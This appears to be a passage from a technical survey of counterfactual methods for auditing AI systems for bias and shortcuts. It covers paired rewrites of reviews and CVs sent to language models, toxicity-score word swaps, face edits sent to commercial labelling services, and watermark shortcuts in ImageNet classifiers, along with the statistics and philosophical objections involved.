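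In one test, Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected the score, which it should not. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. From the usual comparison, between the original and this rewrite, one would conclude that the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect from comparing the two rewrites was zero. As the researchers added more mistakes, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

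The proof that this works assumes that the side changes follow the same distribution in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Correcting spelling fits these assumptions well. A rewriter that made a comment politer when removing an insult and harsher when adding one would violate them, and the method would count the change of tone as an effect of the insult. The extra rewriting is affordable, at about $60 for both rounds on 25,000 reviews.

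### Statistics for many features

Pairing each edited text with its own original removes the differences between one text and another. For scores, the auditor averages the differences within pairs. For yes/no answers, only pairs with two different answers are informative. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. It invited only the White-named applicant to a phone screen in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. If race made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements should split about evenly, which McNemar's test checks:

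(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

With so many pairs, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the auditor should also report its size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Replacing the gendered words with female ones lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The drop was highly significant, but the swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most biographies scored far from the threshold between the two answers.

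Testing many features creates false positives. With 172 patterns and three labels, Ravuru and Srivastava had 516 combinations to test. If none of the associations were real, a 5% threshold would still pass about 26 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so their threshold became 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, and two small gaps were no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the *UNMASK* filter uses, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This aims to keep false positives to at most 5% of the accepted findings on average.

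A significant change in a model's output after a feature is edited may still have nothing to do with that feature. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using paraphrases that changed about as many words as each targeted edit. The targeted edits had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, and none of those 5 involved gender.

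These results do not rule out an effect of gender. The study of medical advice used only 100 patient descriptions, and any paraphrase that altered the meaning would make the baseline for comparison too high. The share of changed answers also ignores direction. Paraphrases may change answers equally in both directions, while a gender swap could change the same number, always to women's disadvantage. Direction matters most for discrimination, and the biography experiment did find a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues note that their most sensitive measures require the probabilities of possible answers, which some commercial language models do not provide.

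### Identity words in toxicity scores

Swapping one word in a fixed sentence avoids most of these rewriting problems, and was one of the first ways outsiders found bias in a deployed text classifier. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In August 2017 it scored "I am a woman" as twice as toxic as "I am a man", according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). "I am a gay woman" scored only 9 points higher than "I am a gay man", so the effect of one word depended on the others. Anyone could find this with four queries, but explaining it required knowledge of the training data, in which most comments with identity terms were toxic.

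*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared Perspective's first and sixth versions on 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms. The sixth version was less biased, but some bias remained. Instead of templates, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used a language model to rewrite real comments without their references to a sensitive attribute. It reports changes in score rather than label because each website sets its own threshold.

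*Lost in Moderation* (2025) applied word swaps to several commercial moderation services, using 34 terms for marginalised groups. In its illustrative example, the average toxicity scores were 0.33 for "Being White is fun", 0.31 for "Being Black is fun" and 0.21 for "Being Asian is fun". It is unclear what such gaps mean in practice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports that Perspective's scores did not correspond to severity or to agreement among human raters, and that its developers retrained it without announcement. An audit of such a service therefore applies only to the version tested.

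### Names and other cues in CVs

Recent audits of language models in hiring follow the design of older experiments that sent employers identical applications under different names. It is harder to say what changing someone's race or sex would mean, but employers do see names. Gao and colleagues used real US job postings and asked 14 models for a yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. The later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names, which reached 3.01 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. For gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model they tested from the earlier generation.

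Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no such preference. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To check what they could have missed, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was significant only before correction.

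The models usually detected obvious audits. When candidates had otherwise identical applications, the models ranked them all equal, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore measured racial gaps in rankings using applications of varying quality, with the same mix in each group. In these rankings, being listed first still raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect they found.

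In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 CVs for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated salaries. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

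This gap combines the effect of apparent sex with that of the descriptions. To separate them, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female-coded descriptions, and female ones with the male-coded descriptions. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary for all four models, whether the model acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Male names, titles and pronouns raised it significantly for three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, by 1.19% to 1.47%, but for only one acting as a senior expert. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions explained the gap, and the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect. An auditor who tested only the complete versions would have attributed the differences to the applicant's sex, though they came partly from the words "decisive" and "empathetic".

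The choice of cue can also change the conclusion about race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with more than 14 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group led to different estimates of bias, sometimes in opposite directions. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the applications for Vohra and Ravikiran's study, warns that Hispanic names may also suggest that a person was born abroad. Auditors can reduce the influence of any one name by using many, as *Bias in the Tails* (2026) does with 320 first names.

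A CV without a name is a limited control for detecting racial bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. An auditor who compared only the Black-named CV with the nameless one might have mistaken a reaction to names in general for racial bias.

All these hiring studies queried general-purpose language models with the researchers' own instructions. An employer's screening software may add its own instructions, filters and thresholds. Gao and colleagues mention a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday, a large supplier of such software, must face claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. To test a product like Workday's, an auditor would have to submit the paired applications to the product itself.

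## Editing faces sent to commercial image-labelling services

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) used only query access to audit four commercial image-labelling services: Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai. Each service had a vocabulary of thousands of labels, such as "nurse" or "engineer", and returned the ones it detected with confidence scores. Joo and Kärkkäinen sent the services edited photographs to test whether making the same person look more feminine or more masculine, or Black or White, changed how often a label appeared. As an example of how biased labels could matter, they describe a search engine that ranks clinics using the labels on doctors' portraits, so any bias in the labels would carry over to the ranking.

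The results are now history, since they apply only to the versions that ran when the researchers sent their pictures.

### Making the edited photographs

Joo and Kärkkäinen took 129 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and searched Google Images for each. Many searches returned mostly one gender or race, so they added words such as "female" and "African American" to the queries for variety. They discarded pictures without a face.

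Their generator was an encoder-decoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses a picture into a list of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the picture from that list. They adapted FaderNetwork, a design that also gives the decoder the person's gender as a separate number. During training, a third network learns to predict gender from the encoder's list alone, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If the encoder succeeds, its list no longer reveals gender, so the decoder must rely on the separate number. Changing that number should then change how masculine the rebuilt face looks without changing anything else.

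The decoder can learn correlations in the training photographs. If the women in them smiled more than the men, for example, it could learn to add a smile whenever it made a face more feminine. To prevent this, Joo and Kärkkäinen gave the decoder separate numbers for traits such as smiling and age, and held those fixed. They also kept only the changes to facial skin, so that the hair, clothes and background stayed unchanged.

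The gender number ranged from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine), with 0 as neutral. Each photograph had seven evenly spaced versions. A second generator varied race in the same way, from Black to White, but made only five versions per photograph to save money.

### Calculating a slope

For each label, Joo and Kärkkäinen calculated the share of photographs that received it at each of the seven steps. They then divided each share by the share at the neutral step and fitted a straight line to the results.

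Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs, and a service labels 130 of the most feminine versions "nurse". The count drops by 10 at each step, to 100 at neutral and 70 for the most masculine versions. Dividing each count by the neutral count of 100 gives 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and makes it possible to compare common labels with rare ones. The value falls by 0.6 while the gender number rises by 4, so the slope is −0.15. Google's actual slope for "secretary" was similar, at −0.14.

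Joo and Kärkkäinen list the labels that have a slope steeper than 0.03 in either direction and a p-value below 0.001, leaving out plain ones such as "face". The table counts these labels. A negative slope means a label appeared more often on feminine or Black versions, and a positive slope means it appeared more often on masculine or White ones.

| Service | Labels that moved with gender | Steepest gender slope | Labels that moved with race | Steepest race slope |
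|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | "Attorney", 0.113 | 0 | None |
| Google | 7 | "Fashion model", −0.262 | 1 | "Beauty", 0.06 |
| IBM | 39 | "Scientist", 0.254 | 17 | "Woman orator", −0.69 |
| Clarifai | 19 | "Film director", 0.342 | 18 | "Democracy", −0.09 |

Many of the gender results match stereotypes. Amazon, Google and IBM applied "nurse" more often to feminine faces, and Clarifai did the same with "receptionist". Google applied "engineer" more often to masculine faces, and Clarifai did the same with "surgeon". Exceptions included IBM's "workman" and "laborer", which appeared slightly more often on feminine faces.

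For race, Clarifai gave "physician", "beautiful" and "skillful" more often to White versions of the faces and "musician" and "cheerful" more often to Black ones. IBM gave "scientist", "President of the U.S." and "first lady" more often to Black versions, the last two perhaps because its training pictures included the Obamas. If so, the service was partly responding to resemblance to particular people.

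Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the services learned such associations from skewed web images. In their image searches, 86% of the people in the results for "nurse" were female, and 86% in the results for "software developer" were male. The explanation is plausible, but they could not check it against the services' training data.

### Extrapolated faces and rare labels

The generators were trained only on gender and race values between −1 and 1, so half of the range from −2 to 2 lies outside the training data. Joo and Kärkkäinen say that the extrapolated faces still look natural. But these faces largely determine the result, because a fitted line depends most on the points furthest from its centre. If the seven gender values include both ends of the range, the four outside the training range account for 93% of the weight in the slope. For race, the two outermost versions account for 80%.

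The design protects against some errors. Every version, including the neutral one, has passed through the generator, so blurring that affects them all equally cannot produce a slope. A distortion that grows equally towards both ends would bend the line without tilting it, but an unintended change that appears mainly at one end could tilt it. If the feminine versions gained lipstick, for example, the service might be assigning the label "fashion model" because of the make-up.

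Dividing by the neutral share also makes the slope unstable for rare labels. Suppose a label appears on 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 photographs across the seven steps. The slope is −0.375. If the neutral version of one more photograph had received the label, the slope would have been −0.30, and if one fewer had, it would have been −0.50. For a label with 100 photographs at neutral, one more or fewer would change the slope by about 1%. The significance test doesn't reveal this instability, because dividing all seven values by the same number leaves the p-value unchanged.

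IBM's slope of −0.69 for "woman orator" may be an example of this. A slope that steep requires at least one of the two Black versions to have received the label 2.3 times as often as the neutral version, which could easily happen if the neutral version received it only a few times. The published tables give slopes without the underlying counts, so readers cannot check whether the neutral count was that small.

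Joo and Kärkkäinen conclude that the services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender. The totals in their tables, 36 labels for race and 68 for gender, support this, although the two counts were almost equal for Clarifai. But the comparison was uneven. If they calculated p-values from the average at each step, a label needed a correlation of about 0.99 with the race number to qualify, but only about 0.95 with the gender number, because race had five data points and gender had seven. There is also no reason to think that one unit of "race" is as large a visual change as one unit of "gender".

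### Choosing the feature or searching for it

*Gender Slopes* tests specifically for the effects of gender and race, but Joo and Kärkkäinen did not choose the labels in advance and recorded whichever of the thousands changed. An open-ended search on the label "nurse" might have found that it depended on a stethoscope or a white wall, which their test could not have revealed, but that result would not have shown whether the label depended on gender.

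McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, used a design between these two. They trained a generator to produce faces of a requested gender from one of four regional groups, then let an optimiser choose what to request next, based on which faces a commercial classifier got wrong. They also rewarded the optimiser for trying faces unlike the failures already found. This method needs only query access and finds errors efficiently. But the faces are different people, so a failure on one does not show which feature caused it.

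### Counterfactual fairness

Joo and Kärkkäinen describe their audit as a measurement of counterfactual fairness, a term that comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

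P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, Ŷ the prediction, and U the background factors that none of the observed features cause. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model. One infers U from the person's actual features, sets A to a′, and then recalculates every feature that A influences.

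This last step makes the definition different from simply swapping the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer doesn't use race, so changing the race on an application wouldn't change the price. Yet the pricing is not counterfactually fair, because a driver of that race would have been less likely to buy a red car had they been of another race.

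A second insurer might use both car colour and race, and discount the redness that race explains. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a simple linear case, this amounts to pricing on aggressiveness alone, which is counterfactually fair. An auditor who swapped only the race would see the second insurer's price change and the first insurer's stay the same, and would wrongly conclude that the second insurer was the unfair one.

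The face edits have the same limitation. Hair and clothing depend partly on gender, so they can act as proxies for it, as other columns can in a table. Joo and Kärkkäinen held both fixed, so a service that ignored facial skin and labelled anyone with long hair "nurse" would have had a slope of zero. The slopes they measured therefore capture only the direct response to facial cues, which is narrower than counterfactual fairness.

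### Whether an edit can change race or gender

Some philosophers and legal scholars object that no edit to a picture can change a person's race or gender, because neither is a separable visual property. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) makes this argument about race.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such manipulations are possible in practice, but objects to the concept of race behind them. If racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other historical practices, then skin colour is only a sign of race, and a test that changes skin colour treats race as if it were nothing more than that sign. Race also affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so two candidates who supposedly differ only in race are not otherwise identical.

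Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar argument to algorithms by considering three views of race. On the sceptical view, race does not exist, so there is nothing to change. On the constructivist view, it is a social position, which one cannot change in a single person while keeping the rest of the world the same. The edit fits well only with the view that race is a set of biological traits, which they consider scientifically outdated.

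The usual reply is that the test changes perceived race. Kusner and colleagues offer a version of this reply, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject, arguing that people also disagree about what they perceive as race. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) gives a more careful reply, using an example from Kohler-Hausmann. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Giving a commoner a cape and stick does not make that person a Royal and cannot explain why Royals have their privileges, but it is still a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently.

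Weinberger argues that an experiment of this kind changes a signal, which is informative only if it reliably tracks the category outside the experiment. In a well-known study with Black and White names on CVs, the researchers checked this with a survey and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans but did not strike respondents as Black.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) respond that perceiving someone's race often involves perceiving other things about them, such as their social class. A researcher then has to decide whether to let perceived class vary with race or hold it constant. Statistics cannot settle that choice, because it depends on what race is and which differences in treatment are unjust. They claim that every test of discrimination rests on assumptions of this kind, not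 that such tests are impossible.

These objections affect how the result in *Gender Slopes* should be described, but not the measurement itself, because whether a service returns "nurse" more often for the edited faces does not depend on what gender is. The claim that the label depends on facial skin that the generator associates with women is well supported. Saying that the label depends on gender requires evidence that people see the edited faces as intended, and a reason for leaving the hair out. An auditor who regards long hair as part of looking female should change it with the face, while one who regards it as a separate trait should hold it fixed, and they may get different slopes for the same service.

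### Editing single traits

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues chose not to edit gender in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019). They tested a smile detector they had trained on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs that Joo and Kärkkäinen also used. CelebA labels each face as male or not male. Denton and colleagues argued that an edit based on this label would change several features that people conventionally read as signs of gender, and would reinforce the idea that men and women ought to look that way. They recommend editing only observable traits, such as a beard or make-up.

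The researchers' generator builds a face from a list of 128 numbers. To add make-up, they trained a simple classifier to separate the lists for faces with and without it, then moved each list at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. Changing make-up, apparent age and other traits changed the smile detector's score, although the mouths looked almost the same to the researchers. The detector's answer flipped most often for faces whose scores were already near the threshold.

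Restricting the test to single traits makes the result easier to state, but an edit may still change other traits. Adding make-up often changed the hairstyle or hair colour too, and sometimes added or removed a beard. Denton and colleagues therefore called for people to rate the edited faces, which could distinguish bias in the classifier from bias in the generator.

### Asking people what the edits changed

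Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues collected such ratings on a large scale for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They were responding to an earlier study that tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. In those photographs, almost no light-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that mistook short-haired women for men would therefore have made most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin colour.

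To separate the two explanations, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face for each of eight properties, including age, facial hair, make-up and how fake the picture looked. The analysis used these ratings instead of the traits the generator was meant to produce, so a face meant to be a woman's counted as a man's if the raters saw a man. The researchers removed fake-looking and ambiguous faces, then used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait on errors while holding the other rated traits constant. They collected about 520,000 ratings, including those used to build the generator's controls, in some ten hours. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost roughly $6,200.

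They tested two gender classifiers of their own, which made the same pattern of errors on the parliamentary photographs as the commercial ones. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Errors depended on gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age, and the classifiers misclassified women with short hair more often than women with longer hair.

This is good evidence that comparing groups of real photographs can lead researchers to blame the wrong trait. It does not show that the commercial classifiers were unaffected by skin colour, since Balakrishnan and colleagues chose not to test any, partly to avoid systems that can change unpredictably. All four researchers also had posts at Amazon Web Services, which sells Rekognition.

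The raters recorded some of the generator's unintended changes but not others. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the regression could control for this because the raters had recorded facial hair. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, but the researchers noticed this only after the rating was over. If a classifier used earrings to identify women, it would have made fewer errors on dark-skinned women, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

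*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to face recognition, where a system checks whether two pictures show the same person. The paper used 555,000 human ratings to test three public models.

### Automatic checks on edited faces

In *Counterface*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human raters with software. They also tested face recognition, including two commercial services, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. The test covered 20 traits, such as sunglasses, a thick beard or a smile, in each of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. For each trait in each group, they generated up to 900 pairs of faces, one with the trait and one without, and kept up to 75 pairs that passed three automatic checks: the face had no visible distortion, the intended trait had changed, and no other listed trait had. Commercial AI models that interpret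 images judged the traits.

Edits often caused side changes. Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the first two checks, only 11,821 passed the third, so more than half of the apparently successful edits had also changed something else on the list. The accepted pairs were still imperfect. In a survey, at least one human rater agreed with the software's decision to accept a pair in 84% of cases, but a majority agreed in only 63%.

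This design also avoids changing anyone's race or sex, because it adds the same trait to faces from different groups and compares the resulting error rates. When the threshold was set so that Rekognition wrongly matched different people 0.1% of the time, adding sunglasses made it fail to recognise 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women as the same person. In the other six groups, the figure was between 0 and 4%. Each group had 75 pairs, so 24% is 18 failures, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. However, an error in the edits that mainly affected East Asian faces could have contributed to it.

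## Finding a watermark shortcut in ImageNet classifiers, with and without gradients

In the face audits, researchers chose the features to test. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-ended search that found an unexpected shortcut. The search used classifiers for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including "granny smith", the green apple. When the researchers looked for small changes that would make a classifier label other pictures "granny smith", marks resembling text kept appearing in the altered pictures.

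Almost none of the Granny Smith training photographs contain text, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They checked the roughly 1,300 training images for the class by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked pictures, but apparently none has such a large share with the same mark.

The same method exposed a shortcut for the white shark class. Starting from a picture of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark, while the search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Many white shark training photographs show the bars of the cage that protects the diver. A saliency map of the reef picture could not have revealed this shortcut, because the picture contained no cage. For "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up to the camera, the search added human fingers and faces, a shortcut that was already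 known.

### How the search made the edits

For a picture x₀ and a target class k, the search looks for the picture x that maximises

log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε

where p(k | x) is the classifier's probability for the target class and ε is a budget for the total change. Wachter and colleagues had balanced closeness against the target with a weight, λ, but a budget is easier to interpret. The size of the change is

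‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

summed over every colour value of every pixel, each between 0 and 1.

The exponent p determines whether the search tends to make a few large changes or many small ones. Changing one value by 1 gives a distance of 1 for any p. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each gives a distance of 1 if p is 1, about 0.22 if p is 1.5, and 0.1 if p is 2. With p = 2, spreading the change adds so little distance that the search alters the whole background. With p = 1, it turns single pixels garish colours. Boreiko and colleagues settled on 1.5, which kept most changes on or near the object.

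At each step, the search computes the gradient, finds the picture within the budget that lies furthest along it, and moves part of the way towards that picture. It takes 75 steps from each of five starting points and keeps the best result. In one example, it changed a picture that the classifier labelled "bell pepper" with 95% confidence into one labelled "granny smith" with 94% confidence.

The edited pictures need some interpretation. Eighteen machine learning researchers judged that the edits added meaningful features of the target class in 63% of cases, but that the results looked realistic in only 38%.

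### Testing the watermark on real photographs

To confirm the shortcut, Boreiko and colleagues pasted an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark onto unedited photographs. On the bell pepper picture, the watermark alone changed the label to "granny smith", with 65% confidence. They then added it to every picture in their test set and compared three classifiers. The first, the only one used in the search, was a version of the common ResNet-50 design trained to resist adversarial examples. The second was an ordinary ResNet-50. The third was EfficientNet-B7, a more accurate classifier also trained on a much larger private collection of images.

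In the table, precision is the share of pictures the classifier labels "granny smith" that do show one. The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 Granny Smith pictures, and therefore about 30,000 pictures in all.

| Classifier | Accuracy on all classes, without → with watermark | "Granny smith" precision | Pictures wrongly labelled "granny smith" |
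|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 3 → 13 |

Adding the watermark multiplied the ordinary ResNet-50's total mistakes by about 1.6 and its wrong "granny smith" labels by about 7. For EfficientNet-B7, the factors were about 1.2 and 4. Some extra mistakes are expected in every class because the watermark covers part of the picture, and its lines also resemble features of other classes, such as "bow" and "safety pin". But the much larger rise in wrong "granny smith" labels is good evidence that both classifiers associate the watermark with the apple, even though the search used neither of them.

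The effect is also rare. Even for the ordinary ResNet-50, the watermark added only about 19 wrong "granny smith" labels among roughly 30,000 pictures. The watermark seems to matter mainly for pictures that already look a little like a green apple, such as pictures of bell peppers.

Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the private image collection contains the same watermarks, because EfficientNet-B7 also has the shortcut. They may be right, but EfficientNet-B7 also learned from ImageNet's labelled images, which alone could explain the shortcut.

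### Why a plain search in pixels gives adversarial examples

The researchers searched the robust classifier because the method fails on the ordinary ResNet-50, where it reached high confidence in the target class without adding anything a person would recognise.

The number of pixels explains much of this. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would be too faint to see, but it would raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Drawing a convincing apple might raise the score by less while changing the picture far more. Deep networks are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness. This problem did not arise in Wachter's search because each student record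 had only three values.

One remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains repeatedly on correctly labelled pictures that have been altered to fool it. Faint patterns then no longer fool the classifier, and the search has to produce something that resembles the target class or a shortcut for it. The robust ResNet-50 was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 57.5% against 76.0%. A more important problem for an audit is that adversarial training produces a different classifier. An outsider cannot retrain a company's product, and results from a robust substitute may not apply to it.

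The DVCE method uses a robust classifier as a helper. It compares the gradient of the classifier under study with the helper's gradient, and if the two point in very different directions, it turns the first towards the second (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025, *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*). The edit may then mainly show what the helper has learned.

### Generators and their habits

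Another remedy is to create the image with a generator. Many generators build an image from a short list of numbers, and the set of all such lists is called the latent space. A search that changes these numbers instead of the pixels can only produce images the generator can make, which rules out most invisible patterns. Latent Shift and Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration both use a generator this way.

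Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, learn to remove noise from pictures, so they can turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which steers this process with a classifier's gradients. DiME adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and then removes it over 60 steps. An ordinary classifier can't interpret noisy pictures, so at each step the diffusion model first produces a clean version. DiME computes how that version should change to look more like the target class while staying close to the original, and nudges the noisy picture accordingly. Because every clean version requires its own run of the diffusion model, one edit takes about 1,800 denoising steps.

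A generator makes edits easier to interpret, but some of what it draws may have nothing to do with the classifier. This is a risk with ECED, Luu and colleagues' method, which uses a heatmap to find the region that matters most for the original label and confines a diffusion model's edits to that region. With a ResNet-50, it changed the label in at least 98.5% of cases for three pairs of ImageNet classes. In one example, an Egyptian cat became a Persian cat by growing longer and fluffier fur, and Luu and colleagues conclude that such fur would lead the classifier to predict "Persian cat". But the diffusion model also receives the target class as a text prompt, and it learned what Persian cats look like from captioned web pictures, so it might have drawn fluffy fur whatever the classifier relied on. An auditor could check this by running the same prompt without the classifier's gradients, since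 any fur that still appeared would have come from the generator.

Restricting edits to one region can also hide a shortcut. ECED would have edited only the part of the picture that made it a bell pepper, so a watermark could not have appeared in the background.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator, to turn brain scans that a classifier labelled healthy into scans that it labelled as showing a tumour. The edited scans were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that the GAN had learned one transformation and applied it to every scan. Kelly and colleagues add that a shortcut in the classifier may have encouraged this. An auditor looking only at the edited scans could not tell how much of this similarity came from the GAN and how much from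 the classifier.

### TIME: learning the classes from predictions

The pixel search, DiME and ECED all need the classifier's gradients. TIME, the text-to-image method from 2023, needs only the classifier's predictions and uses new "words" instead of gradients. A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, and researchers can add a word by finding numbers that make the model reproduce a given set of pictures. Jeanneret and colleagues first learn a word for the general look of the classifier's training images. They then sort these images by the classifier's predictions and learn a word for each class from the images the classifier assigned to it, such as those it labelled "smiling".

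To edit a photograph, TIME runs the diffusion model backwards, using the word for the predicted class, to find a noisy version from which the model could rebuild the photograph. It then removes the noise using the word for the target class, while pushing the picture away from the predicted class. If the classifier's label doesn't change, TIME repeats the edit with more noise or a stronger push.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared TIME with two of their gradient methods, DiME and ACE. ACE keeps only the regions that an edit changed most and restores the rest. The classifiers predicted whether celebrities were smiling and whether they were young. Each cell gives the figure for smiling first, then the figure for age.

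| Method | Access | Label changed | Still recognisable as the same person | Average number of attributes changed | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradients | 97.0%, 97.0% | 96.7%, 95.0% | 2.63, 2.10 | 163 |
| ACE | Gradients | 95.0%, 95.0% | 100%, 99.6% | 1.56, 1.53 | 62 |
| TIME | Labels | 97.1%, 89.9% | 96.6%, 79.3% | 2.97, 4.19 | 45 |

TIME did about as well as the gradient methods at changing the label for smiling. For age, it failed more often, and face recognition software no longer matched about a fifth of its successful edits to the original person. It did worse still on street scenes, where the classifier predicted whether a car should stop or drive on. TIME changed the label in 82% of cases, against 90.5% for DiME and over 99% for ACE, but it redrew most of each scene. Some results were still informative, such as one in which the red lights disappeared, motion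 blur appeared, and the prediction changed from "stop" to "move forward".

Jeanneret and colleagues do not report how many queries TIME needs, but judging from the procedure, it should need one for each picture used to learn the classes, plus up to four for each edit. That is few enough to be practical with many services.

For an audit, the way TIME learns its words is a more serious weakness than its image quality. A class word captures whatever the pictures with that label have in common, including features the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier predicts age only from wrinkles, but most of the people it labels "young" in a collection wear lipstick. TIME may then smooth the skin and add lipstick, and the label will change only because of the skin. The odds ratios for negation words have the same problem. The edits can suggest features to test, but the auditor still has to change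 each one separately.

### Removing parts of a picture

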